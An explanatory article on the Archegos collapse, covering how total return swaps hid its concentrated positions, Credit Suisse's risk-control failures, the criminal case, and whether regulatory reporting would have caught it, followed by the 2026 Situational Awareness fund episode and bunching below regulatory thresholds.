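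Credit Suisse had traded with Hwang since 2003 and kept him as a client. It first reviewed the risk he posed to its reputation in 2015, after a routine compliance check turned up the guilty plea and a trading ban in Hong Kong. The staff who handled his account dismissed both as isolated events, and the bank approved him. By 2016 Archegos had $3.9 billion.

### From $10 billion to $160 billion in a year

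In March 2020 Archegos's largest holdings included Amazon and Microsoft, whose shares are easy to sell in bulk. It had just lost a lot of money as the pandemic hit markets. Over the following year Hwang, who made every investment decision, moved into American media companies and Chinese internet companies with less actively traded shares. The SEC gives these figures for the firm's growth:

| Date | Capital | Gross exposure | Exposure per $1 of capital |
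|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2020 | $1.6 billion | $10.2 billion | $6.40 |
| January 1, 2021 | $7.7 billion | $54 billion | $7.00 |
| March 22, 2021 | Over $36 billion | Over $160 billion | About $4.40 |

Archegos took no outside money, so the $28 billion of capital it added in 2021 must have come almost entirely from gains on its positions. Those gains made it look less leveraged in March than in January, although its gross exposure (the sum of its bets on rising and falling prices) had tripled.

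Some accounts put the exposure at $120 billion, the figure Archegos gave its banks on the evening of March 25, after prices had fallen for several days and it had begun to sell. That total combined $70 billion in bets on rising prices and $50 billion in bets on falling ones. The $160 billion is the SEC's figure for March 22, before the losses began. Archegos's capital fell by about $27 billion between the two dates, so losses could account for roughly two thirds of the $40 billion difference.

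### How a swap works, and why the bank appears as the owner

Archegos made most of its bets on rising prices through total return swaps. Suppose a client wants exposure to $200 million of one company's shares and its bank asks for 15% margin.

1. The client posts $30 million of initial margin and signs the swap. The bank now owes the client any rise in the shares, and the client owes the bank any fall, plus interest and fees.
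2. The bank buys $200 million of the shares as a hedge. If they fall by $20 million, it loses that much on the shares but collects the same amount from the client.
3. Each day the two sides value the swap again. If the shares have fallen, the client posts variation margin, and if they have risen, the client can demand it from the bank.
4. When the swap ends, the bank sells the shares and returns whatever remains of the client's margin.

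The bank earns interest and fees whichever way the price moves. Its remaining risk is that the shares fall and the client can't pay. The bank would then hold shares worth less than it paid for them, with only the client's margin to cover the difference.

Because the bank owns the shares, public filings name the bank and not the client.

Now suppose the client signs the same swap with five banks. It has posted $150 million in margin and has exposure to $1 billion of the company's shares, but each bank sees only its own $200 million position. If the shares fall by 20%, the client owes $200 million, which is $50 million more than its margin. Unless the client finds more cash, each bank is $10 million short.

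The shortfall grows when the banks start selling. One bank might be able to sell its shares over a few days without moving the price much, but four others are trying to sell the same shares. The price drops further, so every bank loses more than it would have if it had been the only one, and no bank can work out that risk from its own contract.

Credit Suisse had a narrow view of Archegos's positions. On March 23 it had roughly $27 billion of gross exposure to the firm, about a sixth of the SEC's total for the day before. The bank's report values the ViacomCBS holding at $5.1 billion, while the SEC's total across all banks is $28.6 billion, so the lower figure must cover only the portion held through Credit Suisse.

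### Staying below 5%

The SEC alleges that Hwang chose swaps deliberately, to limit what the market and the banks could see. Scott Becker, Archegos's head of risk, sent round a daily report comparing the firm's shareholdings with the 5% level that would have required disclosure. When a holding came close, Archegos stopped buying shares and used swaps instead. Prosecutors described the same switch in their indictment, according to Financial Advisor's *Archegos Founder Bill Hwang Hit With Criminal Charges*. The switch was legal in itself, and it kept the same exposure under a different contract.

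The next table combines shares and swaps across all the banks. The percentages are for late March and rely on Archegos's own estimates of how many of each company's shares were available to trade.

| Company | Exposure, July 1, 2020 | Exposure, March 22, 2021 | Share of the company's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViacomCBS (US media) | $1.2 billion | $28.6 billion | Over 50% |
| Tencent Music (Chinese music streaming) | $788 million | $10.0 billion | Over 45% |
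| GSX Techedu (Chinese online teaching) | $1.1 billion | $8.5 billion | Over 70% |
| Discovery, Class A (US media) | $63 million | $7.5 billion | Over 60% |
| iQIYI (Chinese video streaming) | $1.6 billion | $6.3 billion | Over 50% |
| Discovery, Class C | $25 million | $6.0 billion | Over 30% |

The banks hedged their swaps with Archegos by buying the shares themselves, so Archegos's swap orders led to purchases of real shares. In June 2020, when one of Hwang's analysts asked him whether a rise in ViacomCBS was a sign of strength, he answered, "It is a sign of me buying." In early 2021, Archegos's trading in its largest holdings often exceeded 20% of a day's volume and sometimes 40%.

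Rising prices also helped Archegos buy more, because banks owed it variation margin on its gains and it could use that cash as initial margin on new swaps. The SEC alleges that Archegos traded heavily in the last half hour of the day partly for this reason, since the closing price determined the next day's margin.

ViacomCBS shares rose from about $40 in early January to $100 on March 22, then fell and closed at $41.71 on April 23. The banks' forced sales and a large issue of new shares contributed to the fall. According to Law360's *USA v. Hwang*, a running list of news about the criminal case, a former Archegos trader agreed at the trial that Oprah Winfrey's interview with Prince Harry and Meghan Markle had lifted the shares at one point. Even so, a rise of 150% in under three months is hard to explain without Archegos's purchases.

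### What Archegos told the banks

Each bank limited how much exposure it would give Archegos to any one company. By the second half of 2020 Archegos was reaching those limits, so it looked for new banks and asked its existing ones for more capacity. Hwang also persuaded another investment firm to move its GSX position to a different bank, which freed capacity for Archegos at the original bank.

Before agreeing to more, the banks asked how concentrated the whole portfolio was. According to the SEC, Becker told six of them that the largest position was 35% of Archegos's capital. Patrick Halligan, the chief financial officer, had told him to use that number whether or not it was true. The real figure was 80% in October 2020, 98% during November and over 60% in January 2021.

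Becker also told banks that Archegos could sell its whole portfolio within two weeks or, in some conversations, within a month. Internal analyses showed that the largest positions alone would take months to sell. In January he told one bank that the portfolio was mainly in big technology companies and mentioned Netflix, Amazon and Alphabet. None of the three was among the ten largest holdings, and the biggest of them, Amazon, was about 1.3% of capital.

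Two banks came close to discovering the size of Archegos's position in GSX by reading public filings. In February 2021 an employee at one of them noticed that GSX's main disclosed holders were banks and other financial institutions, which would own the shares if they were hedging swaps for Archegos. The employee worried that Archegos might have exposure to almost 20% of the company, when it actually had about 59%. William Tomita, Archegos's head trader, suggested that the filings must reflect other investors' swaps, and the bank let Archegos buy more. He had given the other bank the same answer a couple of months earlier.

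So the filings contained a trace of the position, but a bank had to ask the client whose it was, and the client lied. Some banks had also asked for written assurances. In one contract, Archegos promised that its shares and swaps together came to less than 5% of any company it traded. The bank raised the limit to 20% in December 2020, and Hwang signed the amendment when Archegos was already far above 20% in several companies.

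Archegos gave Credit Suisse a more accurate picture, saying that its portfolio there was representative of the whole and that it preferred to spread new positions evenly among its main prime brokers. It refused to give the size of its holdings elsewhere, but Credit Suisse had a list of six other prime brokers and could have made a rough estimate. In February 2021 a Credit Suisse analyst warned that if a large holding ran into trouble, "all brokers would be looking to exit simultaneously". The analyst's manager later said that he had not focused on that part of the message.

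### Credit Suisse's margin and limits

Credit Suisse could have seen the danger without information from other banks. Until 2019 Archegos posted initial margin of 15% to 25% on its swaps there, averaging about 20%. That year it asked for better terms, saying another prime broker required less margin. At the time its swaps at Credit Suisse were mostly bets on falling prices, which partly offset the shares it held through the bank, and Credit Suisse cut the rate to 7.5%. In return Archegos agreed to post more margin whenever a position became too large relative to daily trading in the stock. Positions regularly exceeded that limit, but the bank never asked for the extra margin.

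Archegos then used the cheap swaps to bet on rising prices. By September 2020, such bets made up more than three quarters of its $9.5 billion of positions at Credit Suisse.

Price gains also made the margin less adequate. Credit Suisse fixed initial margin in dollars when a swap began, and Archegos's swaps typically ran for two years without a reset. If a client posts $5,000 on a $25,000 position, its margin is 20%. If the position grows to $30,000, the same $5,000 is 16.7%, and leverage rises from five times to six. In September 2020 Archegos's average margin on swaps was 5.9%. A month later Archegos told Credit Suisse that all its other prime brokers adjusted margin as the portfolio changed.

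One of the bank's two main limits on its risk from Archegos applied to "potential exposure", the most it would expect to lose in a default if it ignored the worst 5% of outcomes. The limit was $20 million. By August 2020 potential exposure was almost $530 million, but staff had stopped trusting the figure after the bank changed its method that January. Their distrust was justified, since the model put potential exposure at about $220,000 three weeks before the default.

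The other limit capped the loss in a simulated market crash at $250 million, but the simulated loss reached $828 million in July 2020. Credit Suisse switched to a milder simulation, and Archegos was still over the limit. In early 2021 the bank lowered Archegos's credit rating but raised both limits, to $50 million and $500 million.

Even the crash simulation missed part of the problem, because it assumed that the whole market would fall together. In that case, Archegos's bets against market indexes would offset some of its losses, but they would not help much if only ViacomCBS and a few other companies fell. Credit Suisse had encouraged Archegos to add those index bets to reduce its risk.

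In February 2021 the bank's software engineers calculated that Archegos would have to post another $3 billion if the bank applied the same margin rules to Archegos's swaps as it already did to its ordinary shareholdings. The manager who received this figure had covered Archegos in sales and marketing before taking over the risk unit when its head died in 2020. He asked for a less demanding proposal, which came to about $1.3 billion. Archegos kept putting off discussion of it.

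On March 8 a committee of senior executives decided to ask for $250 million if the talks made no progress. Between March 11 and 19, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion of its accumulated gains. The contracts required those payments, but they also let the bank demand more initial margin at three days' notice. Staff considered this a "nuclear" option that could end the relationship. The bank's eventual loss was more than 300 times the roughly $16 million it earned from Archegos in 2020.

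Credit Suisse's report concludes that Archegos probably deceived the bank, but that staff had all the information they needed to see how serious the risk was. The second finding is more persuasive, because a bank hoping to recover money from a client has an interest in saying it was deceived.

### March 22 to 26, 2021

On Monday, March 22, ViacomCBS closed at about $100 and Archegos had more than $36 billion of capital. After trading ended, ViacomCBS announced that it would sell $3 billion of new shares. (Credit Suisse's report has the stock already falling 6.7% that day, but the SEC's value for Archegos's holding works out at $100 a share.)

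ViacomCBS fell by about 10% on Tuesday. Archegos added about $2.6 billion of positions, mostly swaps on the companies it already held. The SEC describes this buying as an attempt to hold up prices. Archegos's capital still fell to $32.7 billion, and banks called for $2.5 billion of margin by the next day.

By Wednesday morning Archegos had almost no cash. ViacomCBS priced its new shares at $85, well below the recent market price, and its stock and Discovery's both fell. Chinese companies listed in New York also dropped after the SEC adopted rules under a new law on foreign companies' accounts, and Tencent Music lost about 20%. That afternoon Becker asked one bank to return spare margin. He told the bank that Archegos had $9 billion in cash and was not in distress, and it sent $248 million.

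Archegos lost 48% of its capital on Wednesday and ended the day with $16.9 billion. That evening it told its banks that it could not meet the $10.7 billion of margin calls it expected on Thursday. Halligan told Becker to tell one bank that the firm had about $20 billion of assets left, and Credit Suisse heard the same figure on its own call. The head of Credit Suisse's investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled that they had not heard of Archegos before this.

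On Thursday Credit Suisse called for more than $2.8 billion in margin and received nothing. Archegos's capital fell to $9.2 billion. That evening it held a call with its prime brokers, told them its portfolio totaled $120 billion and asked them to hold off while it sold its positions gradually. Most of them had probably not heard the size of the whole portfolio before. They refused, and Credit Suisse sent a notice ending its contracts with Archegos.

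The banks sold heavily on Friday. Goldman Sachs organized sales of large blocks of shares and invited Credit Suisse to take part. Credit Suisse sold $1.27 billion of Baidu, Tencent and Vipshop shares that way. It tried to keep its other sales to 2% or 3% of average daily volume to avoid pushing prices down. It sold just over $3 billion in total that day and still had a great deal left.

### Which banks lost money

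Over the weekend the banks discussed coordinating the sale of their overlapping positions. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank declined. On Sunday Credit Suisse, Nomura and UBS agreed to coordinate among themselves.

| Bank | Loss | Joined the coordinated sale |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | $5.5 billion | Yes |
| Nomura | $2.9 billion | Yes |
| Morgan Stanley | About $1 billion | No |
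| UBS | $774 million | Yes |
| Goldman Sachs | Immaterial | No |
| Deutsche Bank | Immaterial | No |
| Wells Fargo | Immaterial | No |

Speed probably explains much of the difference in the banks' losses. The first banks to sell got better prices and pushed prices down for the rest. Credit Suisse was still selling blocks of shares in mid-April, when ViacomCBS was worth less than half its peak. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because Morgan Stanley lost about $1 billion even though it wasn't one of the slower sellers.

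Margin also affected the banks' losses. On March 23 Credit Suisse's average margin on the swaps was about 9.4%. The head of the bank's risk unit recalled Archegos saying that its other prime brokers charged 15% to 20%. If Credit Suisse had collected the extra $3 billion in February, and Archegos had kept the same positions there, the bank would have lost less than half as much. But Archegos might well have taken its business elsewhere, which would have moved the loss to another bank. Neither the SEC nor Credit Suisse gives the margin each of the other banks held, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the difference in losses was due to margin and how much to speed.

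### The criminal case and the investors' lawsuits

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced racketeering and fraud charges against Hwang and three others in April 2022 (*Four Charged In Connection With Multi-Billion Dollar Collapse Of Archegos Capital Management*). Hwang's lawyer told the jury that the trading was legal. Becker testified for the prosecution. Neither Hwang nor Halligan testified.

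The jury convicted Hwang on July 10, 2024, and in November Judge Alvin Hellerstein sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The judge refused Hwang's request to serve the last six and a half years at home (Bloomberg Law, *Bill Hwang's Bid to Reduce 18-Year Prison Term Is Rejected*, 2024). Halligan received eight years. Becker avoided prison in September 2025 because he had cooperated.

Hwang owes the banks $9.4 billion in restitution, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Archegos Employees to Join Banks Seeking Money From Hwang* (2025). The judge ruled that five former employees, who had lost $10 million in pay, should receive their money before the banks.

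Hwang and Halligan have appealed their convictions. In December 2025 Hwang also asked the court to cancel the restitution order, arguing that it was tainted because the judge's clerk had accepted a job at Davis Polk, which represents Morgan Stanley, one of the banks due to receive the money (Berg, 2025, *Archegos Founder Says Davis Polk Job Offer Taints Restitution*). In July 2026 Law360's list showed no decision on the appeal or the restitution request, and both may still be pending.

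The criminal case was about false statements and manipulated prices, not about the use of swaps to stay below 5%. The swaps did come up when investors in companies Archegos had bought into sued Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, alleging that the banks knew Archegos could not meet its margin calls and sold before anyone else found out. At a hearing in May 2025, appeals judges called it uncomfortable that Hwang had quietly built such large positions, but noted that the SEC allowed these swaps, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Get Receptive Judges in Archegos Appeal* (2025).

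The court ruled for the banks on September 16, 2025, and Paul, Weiss' *Second Circuit Limits Insider Trading Liability for Prime Brokers* sets out the reasoning. American law punishes people for trading on confidential information when they breach a duty to the company whose shares they trade or to the source of the information. Archegos owed no such duty to the companies, however large its exposure to their stock, and the banks owed none to Archegos because they dealt with it at arm's length. Stempel reported for Reuters that the court also found no proof that the banks had tipped off favored clients.

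## Would a duty to report have caught Archegos?

A report had to include Archegos's swaps to be useful in March 2021, and it had to be recent because the firm's exposure had tripled in under twelve weeks. No American filing met both conditions. Reports that European banks were already sending to regulators came closer, but they covered only some of the trades.

| Source | Latest information on March 25, 2021 | Swaps included? | Who could read it |
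|---|---|---|---|
| Form 13F | Holdings on December 31, 2020 | No | Anyone |
| Schedule 13D | Stakes that had crossed 5% at least ten days earlier | No | Anyone |
| Form PF, if it had applied to Archegos | Positions on December 31, 2020 | Yes, within totals | US regulators |
| EU derivatives reports | Trades up to the previous day or two | Yes, one by one, if the bank was in the EU | EU regulators |
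| US reports on single-share swaps | None, because the duty began in November 2021 | | No one |

### Public filings

A Form 13F for the end of 2020, due in mid-February 2021, would have listed the shares Archegos owned but not its swaps, which made up most of its bets on rising prices. A Schedule 13D would have added nothing, since Archegos kept its shareholdings below 5%.

The banks' own filings contained indirect evidence of the swaps. ESMA cites an estimate, made by the trade publication Risk.net after the collapse, that at the end of 2020 banks held more than 20% of three companies Archegos had bet on and more than 40% of a fourth. In February 2021 anyone could have added up those holdings and guessed that the banks were hedging large swaps. But the filings did not show whether the swaps belonged to one client or many. Three days after the default, Horta e Costa, Alloway and Hu (2021),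 in *A massive bet on highly secretive derivatives may have sunk Archegos*, still had to rely on people with direct knowledge to explain how the banks had supplied the leverage.

Schedule 13D would have been far more useful if swaps had counted toward the 5% threshold, as they did in Germany and France. Archegos switched to swaps just below that level, so its next sizable purchase would have required a public filing within ten days. Every bank would then have known Archegos's total stake in that company. Hwang might instead have stopped at 5% or spread his bets over more companies, either of which would have made the firm less dangerous. He might also have broken the rule, but only in public filings that the banks could compare with their own records.

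### Form PF

If Form PF had applied to family offices, Archegos would have been large enough to file every quarter. Its last report before the collapse would have covered the quarter ending December 31, 2020, and been due on March 1, 2021.

On this form, managers of large hedge funds divide each fund's exposure by asset class, name its main lenders and estimate how quickly they could sell the portfolio. They also give the size of every position worth at least 5% of the fund's capital, but in 2021 they did not have to name the company. An accurate report from Archegos would have shown about $54 billion of exposure on $7.7 billion of capital. It would probably also have shown that the largest position was more than 60% of capital, based on the SEC's figure for January.

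Those numbers should have worried anyone who read them, especially alongside earlier reports, which would have shown that exposure had grown fivefold in nine months. But by March 22, a regulator relying on the December report would have put Archegos at a third of its actual size and its leverage at seven times capital instead of 4.4. The next report would not have been due until about the end of May, two months after the default.

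The SEC would have had 25 days to notice the report and act on it. Form PF is confidential, so the banks would not have seen it, and the SEC could not simply have ordered Archegos to shrink. Regulators would have had to call the prime brokers and ask what they were financing. They might have done that for a firm with one position worth more than half its capital, but thousands of funds file the form, and the SEC might not have read this filing in time.

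Any report would also have relied on figures from Archegos, which gave its prime brokers a false figure for its largest position. It might have given the SEC the same false figure, although lying to a regulator is riskier than lying to a bank.

### What European regulators already had

Archegos appeared in the EU's derivatives reports despite the exemption for family offices, because its banks had to file them. After the collapse, ESMA searched these reports for Archegos and found hundreds of trades with eight EU counterparties from six banking groups. It used weekly snapshots of open contracts and records of each new trade and each later change. The banks also updated the value of every swap daily.

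Most of the trades had gone through banks in the United Kingdom. Those banks stopped reporting to the EU at the end of 2020 because of Brexit and began reporting to a separate British system. This meant that ESMA could no longer see most of Archegos's swaps, three months before the default.

Even so, the remaining trades showed rapid growth. Archegos's exposure through EU and UK banks nearly tripled during 2020. Between mid-January and mid-March 2021, its exposure through the remaining banks rose by about 365%.

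By February 26 five shares accounted for 80% of Archegos's bets on rising prices. Three quarters of its bets on falling prices were on two funds that track broad market indexes, and the rest were on a few financial firms. Gross exposure was 2.5 times its level at the end of 2020. Net exposure, which subtracts the bets on falling prices from the bets on rising ones, was seven times its earlier level. Its bets on the five shares alone were worth 3.6 times the net figure, so a regulator who looked only at net exposure would have badly underestimated the danger.

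ESMA also followed the shares of one company, which it had to call "stock A" under confidentiality rules. Archegos signed its first swap on them in August 2020. Its exposure was ten times as large by the end of January and 35 times as large by March 17. The share price rose by 80% in about six weeks.

A week before the default, the swaps in ESMA's data covered just over 3% of stock A's freely traded shares and almost two days' normal trading. Neither figure is alarming by itself; the warning signs were the growth and the concentration. Archegos had more than 30% of the available stock in each of its six largest positions. If stock A was one of them, ESMA could see at most about a tenth of the position.

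ESMA dates the first of these signs to two months before the default. That seems a little early, because much of the growth came in February and March. A regulator checking the data at the end of February would have had about four weeks before the default.

Probably no one was checking the data. ESMA published its study in May 2022, 14 months after the default, to show what regulators could do with it, and the study mentions no authority that raised an alarm at the time. ESMA also knew to look for Archegos, whereas a regulator in February 2021 would have needed a routine test to pick it out from every other client, such as a search for firms whose swaps had doubled in two months and were mostly on a few shares. ESMA did not report how many healthy funds the same test would have flagged, so it is hard to know whether Archegos would have stood out.

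So the European records existed but apparently went unused, and the United States had no comparable records. Even a diligent European regulator would have needed data from London and New York to work out the total.

### Was the real problem poor risk control at the banks?

Better risk management would have prevented losses that are easy to blame on missing data. The bank losses listed by ESMA total $10.5 billion, including $300 million at Japan's Mitsubishi UFJ. Credit Suisse had about a sixth of Archegos's gross exposure but took more than half of those losses. No prime broker knew Archegos's total exposure, so not knowing it can't explain why Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Goldman Sachs lost almost nothing.

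Credit Suisse had also ignored its own warnings, raising its limits on Archegos instead of enforcing them. A regulator could have told the bank's staff that Archegos was bigger than they thought, but people who had explained away their own figures might not have acted on the regulator's.

Banks also had a regulatory reason to prefer these swaps. According to the Risk.net article that ESMA cites, the Basel III rules required a bank to hold more capital and stable funding for an ordinary loan to a hedge fund than for a hedged swap that gave the client the same exposure. The swaps that kept Archegos's name out of public filings were therefore also cheaper for its banks to provide.

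Defenders of reporting can reply that even a careful bank could not work out the right margin from its own records. Banks can charge extra margin on a position that would take a long time to sell. Suppose a bank holds shares equal to five days' normal trading and sets the charge accordingly. If four other banks hold the same amount for the same client, there are 25 days' worth of shares to sell, and the charge is much too low. ESMA thinks such charges could have reduced the losses, but warns that they may not have been enough unless the banks knew about each other's positions.

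A fixed minimum has a similar weakness. The international standard sets initial margin on share swaps at 15% if the parties use the standard schedule, which still allows exposure of more than six times the margin. The rule did not cover clients with $50 billion of such derivatives until September 2021, six months too late for Archegos. Even if it had applied, 15% might not have been enough, because two of Archegos's stocks fell by more than 27% on March 26. A bank holding exactly 15% would have had a shortfall of about 12% of the position's value, even if Archegos had paid everything it owed up to the night before.

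Several banks asked Archegos about its other positions, and it lied to them. That is a reason to distrust any report Archegos would have written itself, including Form PF. Swap reports are much less vulnerable to such lies because the banks file them from their own records. A regulator could have added them up without asking Archegos anything.

The objection is right about Credit Suisse, which could have avoided much of its loss by enforcing its own rules. It is less convincing about how Archegos grew so large. Hwang built up his positions by asking one bank after another for more capacity, and at least some of them would probably have refused if they had known he already had exposure to more than half of a company's stock. A refusal in January might still have brought Archegos down, but its exposure was then $54 billion, not the $160 billion it later reached, and the banks would have had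 far fewer shares to sell.

### Situational Awareness, a fund that did report

In July 2026 Situational Awareness, a hedge fund subject to reporting rules, came close to collapsing as Archegos had. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had launched the fund in 2024 to invest in companies that stood to gain from AI. It managed billions of dollars for outside investors, so it had to register with the SEC, file Form PF and publish its holdings on Form 13F.

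Investors followed those public filings closely. The total reported in them grew from $255 million at the end of 2024 to $13.7 billion at the end of March 2026, according to Blarkad's *Situational Awareness LP*, an online table of the fund's filings. The fund submitted the March figures on a Friday in May, and the SEC posted them the following Monday. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) describes the delay as a weekend of suspense.

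But the filing was a poor guide to the fund's risks. Only $3.8 billion of the total was ordinary shares. About $8.5 billion was put options on chip companies. These options gain value when the companies' share prices fall. Form 13F counts an option at the full value of the shares it covers, so the total was not the amount invested. A casual reader could have concluded that the fund was betting against chip stocks, yet four months later a fall in chip stocks nearly destroyed it. The options may have been a hedge for investments that the form doesn't cover, or the fund may have sold them after March. The form also omits borrowing.

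Reports of the fund's size vary. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) gives a peak of $45 billion in capital. The Financial Times put it at more than $20 billion before the crisis, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. About $10 billion was left after a 67% loss in July, which suggests the fund had roughly $30 billion at the start of the month if investors neither added nor withdrew money.

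The Wall Street Journal reported leverage of three to four times. Roytburg takes this to mean three to four dollars borrowed for each dollar of capital, which would make total exposure four to five times capital. If the Journal meant total exposure, the figure is three to four times. Either way, it was close to the 4.4 times that Archegos reached just before its collapse.

The fund owned shares in companies that build physical infrastructure for AI, such as chips and data centers, and bet against software companies that AI might hurt. Baijal argues in *The Situational Awareness Collapse* that both were bets on enthusiasm for AI. When investors lost some of that enthusiasm in July, both sides of the portfolio lost money, while the S&P 500 stayed near its record high. Archegos's bets against market indexes had failed to protect it for much the same reason.

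On July 24 Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that the fall in prices was an opportunity and asked for more capital. Within days the fund was selling shares to meet margin calls, which pushed prices down further. On July 29 he tried to sell part of the fund's stake in the AI company Anthropic, but the deal failed. Before markets opened on July 30, Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund firm, bought most of the fund's public stocks at more than 10% below market prices. Sen and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters that the fund had removed all its leverage and was still up 80% for the year.

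No public filing showed how much Aschenbrenner's fund had borrowed, but the market knew its holdings were concentrated. The newsletter writer Ghose says it was well known that Aschenbrenner ran a concentrated, leveraged portfolio that could face margin calls. According to the Journal, rival traders worked out which shares he owned and bet against them, expecting that he would have to sell. Aschenbrenner blamed part of the loss on trading against stocks that the public associated with the fund.

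Public disclosure might therefore have made the fund more fragile, because traders who can see what a leveraged fund owns can profit by pushing it toward a forced sale. A confidential report to a regulator doesn't carry this risk. Nobody has shown that the rivals relied on Form 13F, though, and the last one was four months old.

The SEC probably had such reports, but on the usual schedule, the latest quarterly Form PF at the end of July would also have described the fund as of March 31. *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) reports that in August the SEC subpoenaed banks for information about the fund's trading. *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money* (Dina, 2026), citing The New York Times, names the banks as Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. An inquiry does not mean that anyone broke the law,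 and the fund said it would cooperate. The subpoenas do suggest that the SEC's regular reports did not contain everything it wanted to know about a large registered fund.

### Why its lenders got their money back

Aschenbrenner used the money from Citadel to pay off the fund's lenders, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, so the losses fell on investors instead. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026) reported in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* that one of those investors, the trading firm Jane Street, lost about $15 billion in July, partly on its stake in the fund and partly on its own bets in Asian markets. Jane Street could afford the loss because it had earned more than $40 billion in net trading revenue so far that year.

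Bank caution may be part of the explanation. Semafor reports that some banks tightened their limits on concentrated, leveraged bets after Archegos. Jefferies had refused to act as a prime broker for Situational Awareness because it worried about the fund's hedging, so at least one bank saw a danger without being told by a regulator. Other banks had strong reasons to be lenient. Goldman Sachs earned more than $200 million in fees from the fund in 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Goldman earned fees of over $200m from Situational Awareness*. By comparison, Credit Suisse earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020.

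The other difference was that the fund's portfolio had a buyer. Streetwise Professor, a finance blog, points out that Citadel took over the whole portfolio with the prime brokers' support, so the lenders did not have to race each other to sell as Archegos's banks had. The shares were probably also easier to sell, because the fund's holdings included Broadcom and Intel, which are far larger than most of the companies in which Archegos had its biggest positions.

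Situational Awareness's lenders called for collateral and were repaid while the fund still had about $10 billion of its own money, whereas Archegos's banks were still selling after its capital had run out. None of Situational Awareness's lenders has published its margin terms, so it is impossible to tell how much of their protection came from careful lending and how much from Citadel. Registration and regular filings did not stop the fund from reaching a level of leverage similar to Archegos's, and it was the collateral and the sale that protected the lenders.

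That protection may soon matter again. JPMorgan has stopped lending to the fund, but by November 2026 Aschenbrenner was talking to other banks, including Jefferies, about borrowing for a relaunch. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

The fund's latest public filing, from mid-November, shows a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian computing company, on September 30. SharonAI's shares fell by 58% in October. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* notes that the filing doesn't show whether the fund still owned the shares when they fell.

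## Do firms hold themselves just below thresholds?

Few firms leave evidence as direct as Archegos's daily reports on the 5% disclosure level, so economists usually use the number of firms of each size to infer whether firms deliberately stay below a threshold. If many employers want to avoid a duty that begins at 50 employees, there should be more firms with 49 employees than expected and fewer with 50. Economists call the excess just below the threshold "bunching".

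Economists first used the bunching method to study taxes, and Kleven's *Bunching* (2016) describes how it spread to other fields. A tax often has a kink, where the rate on each extra dollar rises. A reporting duty usually has a notch, so a firm one dollar over the threshold owes the whole duty. Notches give firms a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold, according to *Bunching Estimation*, an online guide from Method Atlas.

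### Counting the extra firms

Researchers sort firms into narrow bands by size and fit a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold. They then extend the curve across the gap to estimate how many firms each band would contain if there were no threshold. The excess mass, B, is the number of firms observed just below the threshold minus the number expected there. To compare thresholds, researchers divide B by h₀, the number of firms expected in a single band at the threshold:

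b = B / h₀

Here is an invented example with a threshold of $100 million:

| Size of firm | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million to $95 million | 42 | 45 | +3 |
| $95 million to $100 million | 40 | 61 | +21 |
| $100 million to $105 million | 38 | 20 | −18 |
| $105 million to $110 million | 36 | 30 | −6 |

B, the number of extra firms below the threshold, is 24. About 40 firms would be expected in a band at the threshold, so b is 24/40, or 0.6. Each band is $5 million wide, so the excess equals the number of firms normally found in a $3 million range. The two bands above the threshold are 24 firms short, which suggests that the extra firms came from there.

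Unlike the observed counts, the expected counts depend on the curve. Researchers can check them against years when the threshold did not exist, or look for similar bunching at round numbers where no rule begins. Another problem is that a firm's size this year depends on its size last year, so the same firms can stay near a threshold for years. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found that standard methods overestimated bunching among charities.

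### Three ways to end up below the line

Suppose a duty begins at $150 million and an investment adviser manages $160 million. The adviser could return $15 million to clients, move it into another firm with the same owner, or keep all the money and report $145 million. In every case, a chart of reported sizes would show a firm with $145 million.

Only returning the money to clients might reduce risk, though they could give it to another manager. Moving it to a sister firm is reclassification, which changes what the rule measures but leaves the risk unchanged. Archegos also reclassified its risk when it switched from shares to swaps. Some laws forbid specific kinds of reclassification, such as splitting a cash deposit so that the bank doesn't report it. Filing a false report hides the risk and is illegal.

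A bunching test can also miss a split. If the adviser split into two firms of $80 million each, neither would be near the threshold, and the only sign would be one fewer firm above it.

To tell these responses apart, researchers need data besides reported size, such as payroll records, investment spending or a list of which firms share an owner.

### Banks below $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act gave American banks extra duties once their assets passed $10 billion. They had to set up a risk committee, accept a cap on debit card fees, answer to a new consumer protection agency and run annual stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe downturn. Above $50 billion, they also faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and had to prepare a yearly plan for how they would be wound down if they failed.

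Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, examined banks with at least $1 billion of assets between 2001 and 2019. Before the Act, there were 1.09 banks with $10 billion to $11 billion for every bank with $9 billion to $10 billion. Afterwards there were 0.42. The researchers found no similar bunching just below $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers doesn't explain the drop. When Congress relaxed some of the rules in 2018, bunching decreased at both thresholds.

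Alvero and colleagues also used the bunching to estimate what the rules cost. A bank slightly over the threshold can escape the rules by shrinking a little, while a bank far above it would have to give up a lot of profitable business. Between them is a marginal bank that would lose as much by shrinking as by complying. The farther above the threshold that bank is, the more the rules must cost.

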